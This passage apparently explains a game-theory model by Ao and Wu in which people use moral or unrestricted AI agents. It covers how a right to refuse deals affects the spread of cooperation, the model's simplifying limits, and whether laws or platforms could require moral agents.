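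The right to refuse doesn't guarantee the good outcome, because selfish people still have an advantage in other stable outcomes. Refusal can even make matters worse. For example, if walking away were worth half a point, selfish people could have an advantage when cooperators were as rare as one in twelve. At that level, nobody would use the moral agent if there were no right to refuse.

Ao and Wu have no data on how real people would behave, and their model leaves out a good deal. Its people meet only once, whereas in real life someone who cheats may lose customers. They are also either selfish or cooperative, and change type only because the other type earns more. Real parents and teachers pass on values for other reasons, and people might go on admiring fairness even when it earned them less.

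The model implies that people who use moral AI need some protection from those who don't. If nearly everyone else used unrestricted agents, a single cooperator who refused to deal with them would mostly lose business. A law or a large trading platform could require moral agents on both sides of a deal, but whoever wrote the requirement would also decide what counted as moral.
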